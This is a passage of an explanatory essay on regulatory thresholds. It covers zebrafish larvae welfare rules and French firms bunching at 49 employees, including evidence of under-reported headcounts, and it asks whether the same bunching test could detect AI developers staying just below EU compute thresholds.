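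The evidence at day 5 is stronger. *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses* reports that larvae of that age changed their behaviour after exposure to a potentially harmful stimulus, and that stress or fear suppressed the change. This suggests that the response is more than a fixed reflex and that the larva's nervous system can adjust it to the situation. According to the paper, deciding whether such larvae need protection requires more evidence, including on whether they learn to avoid the stimulus.

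These results don't show what a larva feels on day 3 or 4, but they are a reason to run the same tests on younger larvae, because the ability to adjust a response probably doesn't appear suddenly. *Current Methods to Investigate Nociception and Pain in Zebrafish* (Ohnesorge, Heinl and Lewejohann, 2021) describes several methods that could help, including electrical recording and imaging.

### Replacement or relabelling

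Supporters count the use of young larvae as progress. *Diving into drug-screening* describes zebrafish embryos as a replacement for animal experiments or a refinement of them, because embryos probably feel less pain than adults, or none. Using embryos has a real benefit if they feel nothing and the laboratory would otherwise have poisoned adult fish.

The objection is that a larva is still a whole living animal, and that only its legal category changes at 120 hours. *New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos* describes zebrafish as "models in vitro" until that age, a term that usually refers to cells or tissue in a dish. The number of animals also matters. If 1,000 larvae replace 50 adults, total suffering falls only if a larva suffers less than a twentieth as much as an adult.

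The objection is strongest in pain research. *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety* proposes five-day-old larvae as substitutes for adult zebrafish because the two respond similarly to harmful stimuli and drugs. The more closely a larva's responses match an adult's, the better it works as a substitute and the weaker the case for leaving it unprotected. Calling the larva a replacement seems much more reasonable for a 96-hour toxicity test.

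### French companies with 49 employees

In France, a company with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used companies' tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. The records cover about 2.2 million companies a year, and the main analysis uses roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

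The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. In the French data, it is roughly proportional to n^−1.8, where n is the number of employees, so about 4 percent fewer firms should have 50 employees than have 49. The economist Casey Mulligan (2013) points out that the actual number falls by more than half, and that more firms have 49 employees than have 45.

Garicano and colleagues inferred the cost from three features of the data: the excess of firms just below 50, the shortage just above, and the lower number of firms at all larger sizes. They concluded that the rules work like a 2.3 percent tax on labour, partly offset by a fixed saving worth 0.94 of a worker's annual wage. In units of that wage, a firm with n employees pays:

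0.023 × n − 0.94

The French rules cost a firm an estimated one-fifth of one worker's wage at 50 employees and 1.4 times that wage at 100. The estimated cost to the economy is 3.4 percent of GDP, mostly through unemployment, because French wages do not adjust freely. With fully flexible wages, it would be 1.3 percent. Neither GDP figure includes any wider benefits of works councils.

These estimates assume that firms reporting 49 employees actually have 49. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) tested this by recalculating each firm's headcount from social security records, which employers cannot easily falsify, and found that the peak at 49 disappeared.

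The share of firms under-reporting by exactly one employee jumps at a true size of 50, the share under-reporting by two jumps at 51, and so on, each time bringing the reported size to 49. Honest mistakes are unlikely to follow the threshold this closely.

Garicano and colleagues had thought that firms misreporting their headcount was unlikely to explain much, partly because France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with at least ten employees. But Askenazy and colleagues found that the headcount on a tax return usually doesn't affect the tax due, so inspectors have little reason to check it. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared size reaches 50, but not when the true size does.

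Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain how under-reporting can work in a shorter policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. The declared figure is often the only one available to the public, so a union looking for companies that should have a works council will overlook a firm that declares 49.

Garicano and colleagues say their cost estimates also hold up with payroll-based data, so the dispute is not entirely settled. But many firms above 50 employees evidently avoid the duties without staying small, so the true cost is probably well below 3.4 percent of GDP. Supporters of a 2019 law that softened the thresholds had cited the higher estimate before this evidence appeared.

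### Measuring the excess

Economists call a pile-up of cases beside a threshold "bunching". To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the cases well away from the threshold, use the curve to predict how many cases would be near it without the rule, and subtract that prediction from the number observed:

excess = observed − expected

The figures in this example are invented. The curve was fitted to firms with 30 to 45 employees and with 60 to 80.

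| Employees | Observed firms | Expected without the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 104 | 100 | +4 |
| 47 | 110 | 98 | +12 |
| 48 | 126 | 96 | +30 |
| 49 | 168 | 94 | +74 |
| 50 to 54 | 340 | 440 | −100 |
| 55 to 59 | 370 | 390 | −20 |

There are 508 firms with 46 to 49 employees, 120 more than the expected 388. There are 120 fewer firms than expected with 50 to 59 employees, as we would expect if firms had moved from the higher range to the lower one. Chance would typically shift a count of 388 by only about 20.

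The calculation cannot show whether those 120 firms stopped hiring or falsified their forms. To find out, an economist would need to repeat it with an independent count of employees. An excess only in the declared figures would suggest false reporting, while an excess that also appeared in the independent count would suggest a real change in size.

### Could anyone test AI developers this way?

Researchers could in principle use the same test to look for an excess of AI models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

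There are too few AI models to show convincingly that developers stay just under a threshold. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* put the number of public models at about 30 above 10^25 operations and 2 above 10^26. Suppose a smooth curve predicts 6 models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, and a researcher finds 10. Even if no developer had changed its plans, 10 or more would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

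Most developers also keep their compute secret. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) had to use outside estimates for well-known commercial models, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the methods for counting operations are unclear. The resulting errors spread a peak just below the threshold over both sides of it. When Garicano and colleagues simulated firm sizes with a typical error of a factor of about 1.6, the effect of the French rule became almost impossible to see. Outside estimates of training compute can easily be that far off.

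The expected number is also hard to predict, because training runs grow quickly and methods keep changing. Better methods can leave a model below a threshold even when its developer is not trying to avoid the rules, as probably happened with GPT-5.

The European Commission is better placed to run the test than outside researchers. It receives notifications only for models above 10^25 operations, but it can ask providers of smaller general-purpose models for their technical documentation, which should normally include training compute. Cloud companies' records of chip use could then serve the same purpose as social security records in France, showing whether developers had stayed below the threshold or only declared that they had.

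There are so few developers that asking about individual decisions may be more useful than statistics. An internal message telling engineers to stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations because of the AI Act would be better evidence than any statistical curve.

### When a rule is meant to hold people back

Bunching can be a sign that a rule is working. Embryo researchers stop before the 14-day limit because the law is meant to stop them there. Zebrafish researchers who finish at 96 hours are also doing roughly what the Directive encourages, if younger larvae do suffer less.

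French lawmakers wanted larger companies to have works councils, and had no reason to want companies to stay small. A firm that stops hiring at 49 employees obeys the law, but its staff get no council and the economy may lose jobs. A firm with 55 employees that reports only 49 defeats the rule more directly, because it denies its staff a council they are already entitled to.

For AI, whether staying just under a threshold is a problem depends on what the threshold triggers. Under the EU's rule, a developer that cuts a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24 avoids the safety duties while producing almost the same model. Under a treaty that banned runs above 10^27, a developer that stopped just short would be complying, and a cluster of models just below the limit would be a sign that the ban was working. The cluster would still be a bad sign for safety if those developers had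 found ways to get the abilities the ban was meant to prevent from the compute they were allowed.
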